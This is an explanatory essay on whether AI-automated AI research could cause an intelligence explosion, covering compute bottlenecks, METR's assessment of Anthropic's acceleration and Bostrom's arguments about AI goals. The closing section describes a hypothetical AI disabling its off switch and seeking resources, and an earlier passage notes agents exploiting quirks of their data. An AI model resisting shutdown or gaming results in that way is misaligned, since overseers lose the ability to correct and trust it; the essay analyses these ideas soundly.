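Developers improve their models by repeating roughly the same six steps. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a different way to filter the training text, and an engineer writes the code for it. The team tries the change on small models, and each trial takes hours or days of computing. If the results hold up, the team combines the change with many others in a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The team then runs automatic tests on the finished model and has people try to make it misbehave. Finally, the company deploys the model, often to a few customers first in case something goes wrong.

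Faster thought shortens the idea and the coding almost in proportion. It also shortens the pauses between small experiments, when somebody has to interpret one result and plan the next trial, but it barely affects the large run. With invented figures, one cycle might look like this:

| Step | Days of thinking and writing | Days of waiting for computers or people | Total days if thinking is ten times faster |
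|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Code | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Small experiments | 10 | 30 | 31 |
| Large run | 5 | 60 | 60.5 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Deployment | 5 | 20 | 20.5 |
| Whole cycle | 80 | 120 | 128 |

The cycle falls from 200 days to 128, which makes it about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant thought would only reduce it to 120 days. As long as each new model needs weeks of training, a succession of new models cannot produce what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, one that happens within hours or days. A fast takeoff would require an improvement that needs no retraining, such as better software around a finished model.

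The general rule comes from a 1967 paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl, which mempko's *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies to AI agents. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

If 90% of a job becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of its old time, so it is 5.3 times as fast. Making the same 90% a thousand times faster makes the whole job 9.9 times as fast, just short of the tenfold limit that Thorstad cites.

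Amdahl's rule treats the slow part as fixed, but AI researchers can work on that too. If they found algorithms that needed half as much computing, the waiting time for the small experiments and the large run in the table would fall from 90 days to 45. With the faster thinking as well, the cycle would take 83 days. In practice, companies often use such a gain to train a more capable model and wait just as long for it. Each large run also includes many ideas, so the length of a cycle limits how soon a new model can start helping with its successor more than it limits how much better the successor is.

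### How far labour can replace compute

Economists approach the same problem through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can take the place of another. If the elasticity of labour and computing power is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, the chips set a ceiling on progress however many researchers there are. A standard formula for this gives labour *L* and compute *K* equal weights and sets both to 1 today:

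output = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity.

Output here means the pace of software progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/*K* + 1/*L*). If compute stays at 1, doubling labour from 1 raises output from 1 to 1.33, a tenfold increase raises it to 1.82, and unlimited labour only doubles it. Slightly higher elasticities give very different ceilings.

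| Elasticity | ρ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | Just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing and argued that an elasticity that low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note he describes as rough. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but gives several reasons to doubt that they apply to AI research. The estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an explosion would change it many thousandfold. They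 also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cites guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Over longer periods, firms also reorganize around whichever input is plentiful, so the measured elasticity moves closer to 1.

Davidson also thinks these ceilings are too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up today's software progress by at most tenfold. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range in which compute would slow an explosion only in its later stages. He tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone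 could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They gathered data on wages, staff numbers and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 company-years. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep costs down will use more compute per employee. If a 1% rise in relative wages goes with a 2% rise in compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

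Whitfill and Wu's first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like easy substitutes. Their second model counted experiments near the size of the largest current models instead of raw compute. Computing had become much cheaper, but the largest models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The elasticity in this model was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an elasticity below 1 would prevent a software explosion unless ideas became easier to find as software improved, and they consider that exception fairly implausible.

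The data are too thin to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, so they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong. Their first estimate also depends on how they calculated computing prices. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they used another method. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate went from above 1 to below it. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap the speed-up at a little over 300, which would matter only late in an explosion.

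Other models assume an answer to the question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sketches a model of research in general with an elasticity of 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, based on the share of American research spending that goes on labour. A thousand times as much cognitive labour would then produce 126 times the research effort with the same laboratories and equipment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves the bottleneck in experiments to future work.

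### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson's strongest reply is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only because it runs them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that size keeps growing. But Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt that such experiments are indispensable, although the number of researchers also rose and may have made up for the shortage.

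Developers already learn a great deal at small scale. They train a series of small models, plot how the results change with size, and extend the curve to the size they intend to build. If they can get a reliable answer from a model a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand small trials with the compute needed for one full-sized trial.

In an Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can teach a stronger one to judge chat responses, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant the student reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The teacher and student models were small, with up to 4 billion weights. When Anthropic tried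 the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model it sold to customers, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic measured the effect there in only one simple way, so the method may still prove useful. But the agents tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they were using, and a faster researcher who does this will produce more false leads to rule out in expensive runs.

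A cleverer researcher could also choose better experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) calculated how much that would help if every test takes the same time. In his model, intelligence is the probability β of picking the best available hypothesis; the rest of the time the researcher picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses would succeed (a different *r* from the returns to research), each choice succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)*r*. If half of the hypotheses would succeed, a perfect chooser (β = 1) progresses only 1.8 times as fast as one with β = 0.1. If one in a hundred would, the perfect chooser progresses 9.2 times as fast, and the advantage can never exceed 10, however few hypotheses would succeed.

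Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, also simulated fields where tests take different amounts of time. A perfect chooser took about 95 times as long to finish in a "physical" field as in a "digital" one, mostly because Luuk had made each physical test last 100 times as long. The ceiling of 10 also depends on his choice of 0.1 as the ordinary researcher's β, and would be 1,000 if that β were 0.001. His model leaves out the possibility that a more intelligent researcher would invent a quicker test or calculate the answer without one. But it shows why the choice of experiments matters most in fields full of bad ideas, and AI research may well be such a field.

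### Swarms of agents

A company with a capable AI researcher could run thousands of copies of it. OpenAI said that around 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. Naam accepts that more agents finish many jobs sooner, though he found only small gains on hard problems. He also cites OpenAI figures showing that tokens per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relation were a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1, and each doubling of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. But agents also use tokens on work other than experiments, and a shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments. In that case, the figures are evidence of a compute bottleneck more than of useless agents.

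Teams of agents also lose information when they pass work to one another. Stanford researchers compared single agents with five kinds of team on reasoning problems, using the same amount of compute for each. The single agent almost always did as well or better, according to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted, and they helped weaker models more than strong ones. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* describes work by NTT Research and Harvard in which larger groups improved up to a point and then sometimes split into camps that interpreted the same evidence differently. Mixing different models helped, which matters because a million copies of one model share its blind spots.

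These results may not apply to newer swarms. The Stanford researchers used models such as Gemini 2.5 in arrangements that people had designed. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and lets them divide the work themselves. Noam Brown, who leads that research, said in 2025 that earlier attempts at cooperation had not worked very well. Swarms might therefore keep improving as developers learn to train them. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar point about research in general, arguing that a forecaster needs to know both how fast research effort grows and how fast people learn to use more of it at once. Epoch still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but says that the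 usual evidence is not enough to predict when.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel's case for a rapid speed-up depends on how easily researchers can check results in AI. A computer can verify a formal proof, so an AI can attempt thousands of problems and learn from every success. Patel argues that AI research offers similar feedback, because researchers can measure whether a change to the training method lowers the model's error on text it has not seen. He also thinks AI research depends less on new concepts and good questions, which Toby Ord says AI systems have shown little sign of producing. Mathematicians need both because their larger aim is to understand, while AI companies mostly want to know what works. Patel writes that persistent trial and error would therefore be worth more in machine learning than in mathematics. He cites a friend at an AI company who believes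 people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

This is a new position for Patel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called training on checkable outcomes "doomed" if a human-like learner was close. His March 2026 interview *Terence Tao* opened with a story about how slowly science can check a correct idea. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits, but his circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older system. Anyone who judged the two theories by accuracy would have rejected the better one. A new kind of AI might likewise do worse than the established kind at first.

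Criticizing Patel's essay, Cindy Wu argued that choosing a good measure is most of the difficulty, because a system trained to raise a score may do so without becoming more able. Patel answered that a real advance would show up on many different measures. Researchers could test how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Wu also said that Patel had skipped over the work of making good training data. He replied with a study he had funded of public data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Machine-learning researchers had made most of those data improvements by filtering text and generating artificial examples, and Patel thinks AI could do the same work.

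His comparison is weakest on checking. A computer can often check a finished proof in seconds, but the final check on a training method is a large training run. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it would think ten times as fast and never stop. If that applied to 90% of the work, and the rest went no faster because it depended on computer runs, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of 8.5. That would fit more than eight years of research into one, which is about as much as Patel's forecast needs. With the invented timetable above, the speed-up would be only 1.6. So his case depends on how far small tests can replace large ones.

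### Chips and factories

More chips would relax all these limits, but a new chip factory takes years to build, and a data centre needs land, electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth in computing will slow because larger projects take longer to complete and investors facing uncertain returns will want to see results from one project before paying for the next. If capability depends heavily on that growth, a slowdown in construction would also slow AI progress. Some sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* think Anthropic's recent gains came from spending on compute that grew even faster than its models' capabilities.

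AI could eventually help to design and build the chips too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that a burst of new technology will lead to an "industrial explosion", in which industry grows faster and faster. But existing industry would have to build the first robots and factories. If software progress had stalled for lack of compute, the wait for new factories would stretch a takeoff from days or weeks to years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

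### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extend the argument to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process by which people and organizations change how they work. For example, factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

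Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Developers of self-driving cars had to improve them through years of driving on real roads, and they expanded slowly because an unreliable car can kill people. Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might speed up research on AI methods without limit. But they expect its share of that work to rise gradually, and they note that developers already rely heavily on it. Even if methods improved very fast, the slower stages would still determine AI's effect on the world.

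The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues disagreed. They had written *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and they replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. Their more important argument was that an AI company can use its own models for research as soon as it has trained them, so an explosion could begin there before hospitals or factories had changed anything. *AI 2027* does include a compute bottleneck. At one point, 300,000 copies of a model that is better than any human at AI research run at 50 times human speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only 50 times as fast because the company lacks the compute for more experiments.

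In late 2025, members of the two groups published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger and more general system, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagreed about how soon it was likely to arrive. Slow adoption is therefore better evidence about AI's effect on jobs and growth than about whether an AI company could automate its own research.

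A technology can also spread slowly across an economy while changing some activities within it quickly. Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that a technology usually spreads through an activity once it is useful enough there to be worth the cost, and that the gain then comes quickly and is soon complete. Different activities reach that point at different times, and AI research could be one of the early ones.

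In November 2026, Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo saw an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that even a 20% chance was high enough to require a plan.

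## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Forecasts like Kokotajlo's and Erdil's depend partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and for years hardly anyone outside the AI companies had data on that. On 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published the closest look so far, after its staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

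According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcounts, staff surveys and records of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms had improved. In return, Anthropic could redact anything in the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

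### How METR built its estimate

The main public evidence is a graph of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number for each model. METR found that Claude models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. A commenter on the forum LessWrong who replotted the graph puts the later trend at 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year. At the old rate, 29 points would have taken nearly two years, which is why METR says that Anthropic made two years of progress in one.

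| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores, other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

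*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the spread of estimates among the work's important limitations. METR has two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index also has no natural unit, so saying "twice as fast" requires assuming that a point gained by a strong model represents as much progress as a point gained by a weak one.

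### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that computing power does not explain the change. Anthropic used more and more of it, but the growth in its training compute did not speed up in a way that would explain the faster progress. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement), hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. The trend also changed at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, which fits with AI speeding up the research.

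From all this, METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and without AI the rate would be 1.2. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't check it.

Anthropic staff described large gains. One researcher told METR that people had found very promising directions just by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called the poll answers very weak evidence because people gave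 them with little thought and individual gains are not the same as the company's overall gain.

METR had good reason to distrust such answers. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took about 20% longer when they could use AI.

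METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but could not get a reliable answer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the trial will underestimate the benefit. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it could not time developers accurately when they ran several agents at once. The 2025 result is poor evidence about the tools of late 2026, though it remains good evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

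Counting code avoids relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this would make a researcher more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried, if each line was as good and as concise as before. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, since METR found in March that many AI-written changes that passed a standard coding test would not be accepted into the real project.

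In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. These figures come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the curve and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation by the end of that year. But Claude probably took over the easier tasks first, so the curve may not predict how soon it can do the rest.

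### Other explanations for the faster trend

Toby Ord argues that the graph partly shows a one-off jump in ability, because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models and larger runs usually bring such jumps. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay similarly found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the points quite well. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the graph was only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had let it publish, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

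The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more far-reaching alternative in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). In the second half of 2024, the best score in the industry began to rise about twice as fast. Nearly all of this change came from OpenAI, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with rewards to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's trend also became about twice as steep, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have got the full benefit of large-scale training with rewards a year after OpenAI did.

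An earlier analysis by Epoch AI makes this plausible. On three measures of ability, reasoning models made a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. The comparison with OpenAI also weakens METR's argument from duration. OpenAI's progress stayed fast after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause, so a lasting acceleration at Anthropic need not come from agents either.

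Todd had noticed a related problem with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the combined growth rate rose even though neither company's own growth rate did. The best score in the industry can likewise seem to accelerate when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

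METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, said he came away convinced. The public data make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but they are much less informative about whether AI caused it. The evidence that might settle that question is mostly in the redacted part.

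### Test scores and real research

AECI measures performance on tasks that are easy to check, such as coding problems with a right answer, so METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement. The index could also understate improvement, because AI scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

METR's best-known measure of AI ability, the time horizon, also depends on easily checked tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The original tasks ranged from one-second software steps to eight-hour research problems, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

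The figure is easy to misread. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was just 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. METR fits an S-shaped curve to such results. The curve of that kind that passes through both points is

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ 289)^0.585],

where *t* is the length of the task in minutes. It gives about 71% for a one-hour task and 43% for an eight-hour one. A model with a horizon of almost five hours therefore still fails more than a quarter of hour-long tasks.

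METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) put the growth at tenfold a year. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR wrote in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks.

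In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that such charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He draws on data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about how their own staff use AI. He finds that real tasks at the two companies are messier and that AI can complete only tasks much shorter than those in some influential forecasts, which have AI doing work next year that would take a person years. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that a person had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

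Naam's data and METR's estimate can both be right. A model that often fails on long tasks can still save researchers much time on short ones, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them. But if AI's ability to work alone is growing slowly, full automation of research is further away than Anthropic's test scores suggest. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company has not released anything as detailed. Nobody can therefore say yet whether its models do better on real work.

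### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A model crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. By then, the company plans to be monitoring its internal AI activity more closely and to have made its models harder to steal.

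In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). It judged that a staff survey Anthropic cited was too small, and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions for the review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but much of its case still depended on evidence the public could not see.

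In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was a factor of just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the private version also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

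In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a planned sale of shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic acknowledged in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against the threshold.

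### What a doubling implies

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, and researchers mostly affect the algorithms. If each source used to provide one unit of progress a year and compute still does, algorithms have to provide three units to raise the total from two to four.

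Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase in algorithmic progress, which would take four to nine times the labour. She then raises her estimate of the labour needed to about ten times, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

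This is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support because METR gives those polls little weight and Cotra's result depends on the elasticity she assumed. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic progress without more compute for experiments, so AI labour could not have tripled it. METR's central estimates therefore count against a bottleneck that tight. An acceleration of 1.4 would not count against it, because algorithms would then have to improve only 1.8 times as fast.

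A doubling alone doesn't show that a runaway process has begun. If Anthropic keeps to its new pace, the two years from October 2025 will bring as much progress as four years at the old pace. Rodriguez describes another possibility, in which two years of progress take one year, the next two take six months, and the rounds after that take three months and then six weeks. If that pattern continued forever, all the later rounds would fit into the same two years. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year also depends on the acceleration compounding. METR has measured only the first year, during which the two paths are identical.

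METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current view. Among its limitations, METR lists that it may have given too little weight to evidence that some growth rates had recently risen again.

The estimate also doesn't show that *r*, the returns to research, is above 1, because that threshold assumes a fixed stock of chips and Anthropic kept adding more. But it can be compared with Naam's earlier claim about the strength of the loop, which on one reading means that feedback adds only 11% to 25% to progress. METR's central figures imply that AI raised the pace of progress from 1.2 to 2 times the baseline, an increase of 67%, which is hard to reconcile with Naam's claim. If the overall acceleration was only 1.3, the low end of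 METR's range, and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, then AI added about 23%, which is within Naam's range.

Whether Anthropic has reached Bostrom's crossover point, after which most of the effort comes from the system itself, depends on whether one counts progress or labour. AI would supply 0.8 of the 2 units of progress, or 40%. But if a researcher's labour is worth ten times as much with AI as without it, AI already supplies most of the labour.

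METR's findings have changed some forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the findings make him think superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff work as if they were four times faster, but Cotra's calculation puts the gain at four times or more. Shlegeris gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast because he had expected something like this. He notes that *AI 2027* placed a comparable acceleration several months later than it appears to have happened.

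An older survey suggests how unusual such views were. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is still below that threefold speed, and it covers only one company.

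Some sceptical claims are now hard to defend. Critics of the intelligence explosion could once cite METR's 2025 trial as the best available evidence that AI slowed skilled programmers down, but METR no longer considers even its newer trial a reliable guide. Anyone who expected AI to make no noticeable difference to AI research until it could do the whole job now has to explain Anthropic's results some other way, as nostalgebraist does. But a single year of faster progress cannot settle Steve Newman's doubt about whether self-improvement would keep accelerating.

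## Whether trained systems would have dangerous goals

Faster progress would be good news if the resulting systems shared people's goals. Bostrom's argument depends on their having different goals, and reasons to interfere with people. Some engineers who expect AI to become very capable reject this part of the argument because the systems they train look so little like the ones he describes.

### What Bostrom claims

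Bostrom set out the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), two years before his book appeared. He claims that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who dislikes pain but doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. A machine could likewise be brilliant and want only to count the grains of sand on one island.

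This answers a common objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to pursue a silly goal. The machine might know that people find its goal silly, but knowing this would not change the goal.

Bostrom argues that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. He calls this instrumental convergence. The means he lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Suppose a machine wants to calculate digits of pi for ten years, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch would raise its chance of finishing from 80% to 100%. A machine that wants to cure malaria and faces the same risk would gain just as much by disabling its switch.

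Bostrom's argument has conditions that popular versions leave out. The agent's goal has to extend into the future, and gathering resources has to be easy enough to be worthwhile, which it may not be for an agent that lacks advanced technology or competes with others as strong as itself. When he writes about a machine that gathers resources without limit, he mostly has in mind a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

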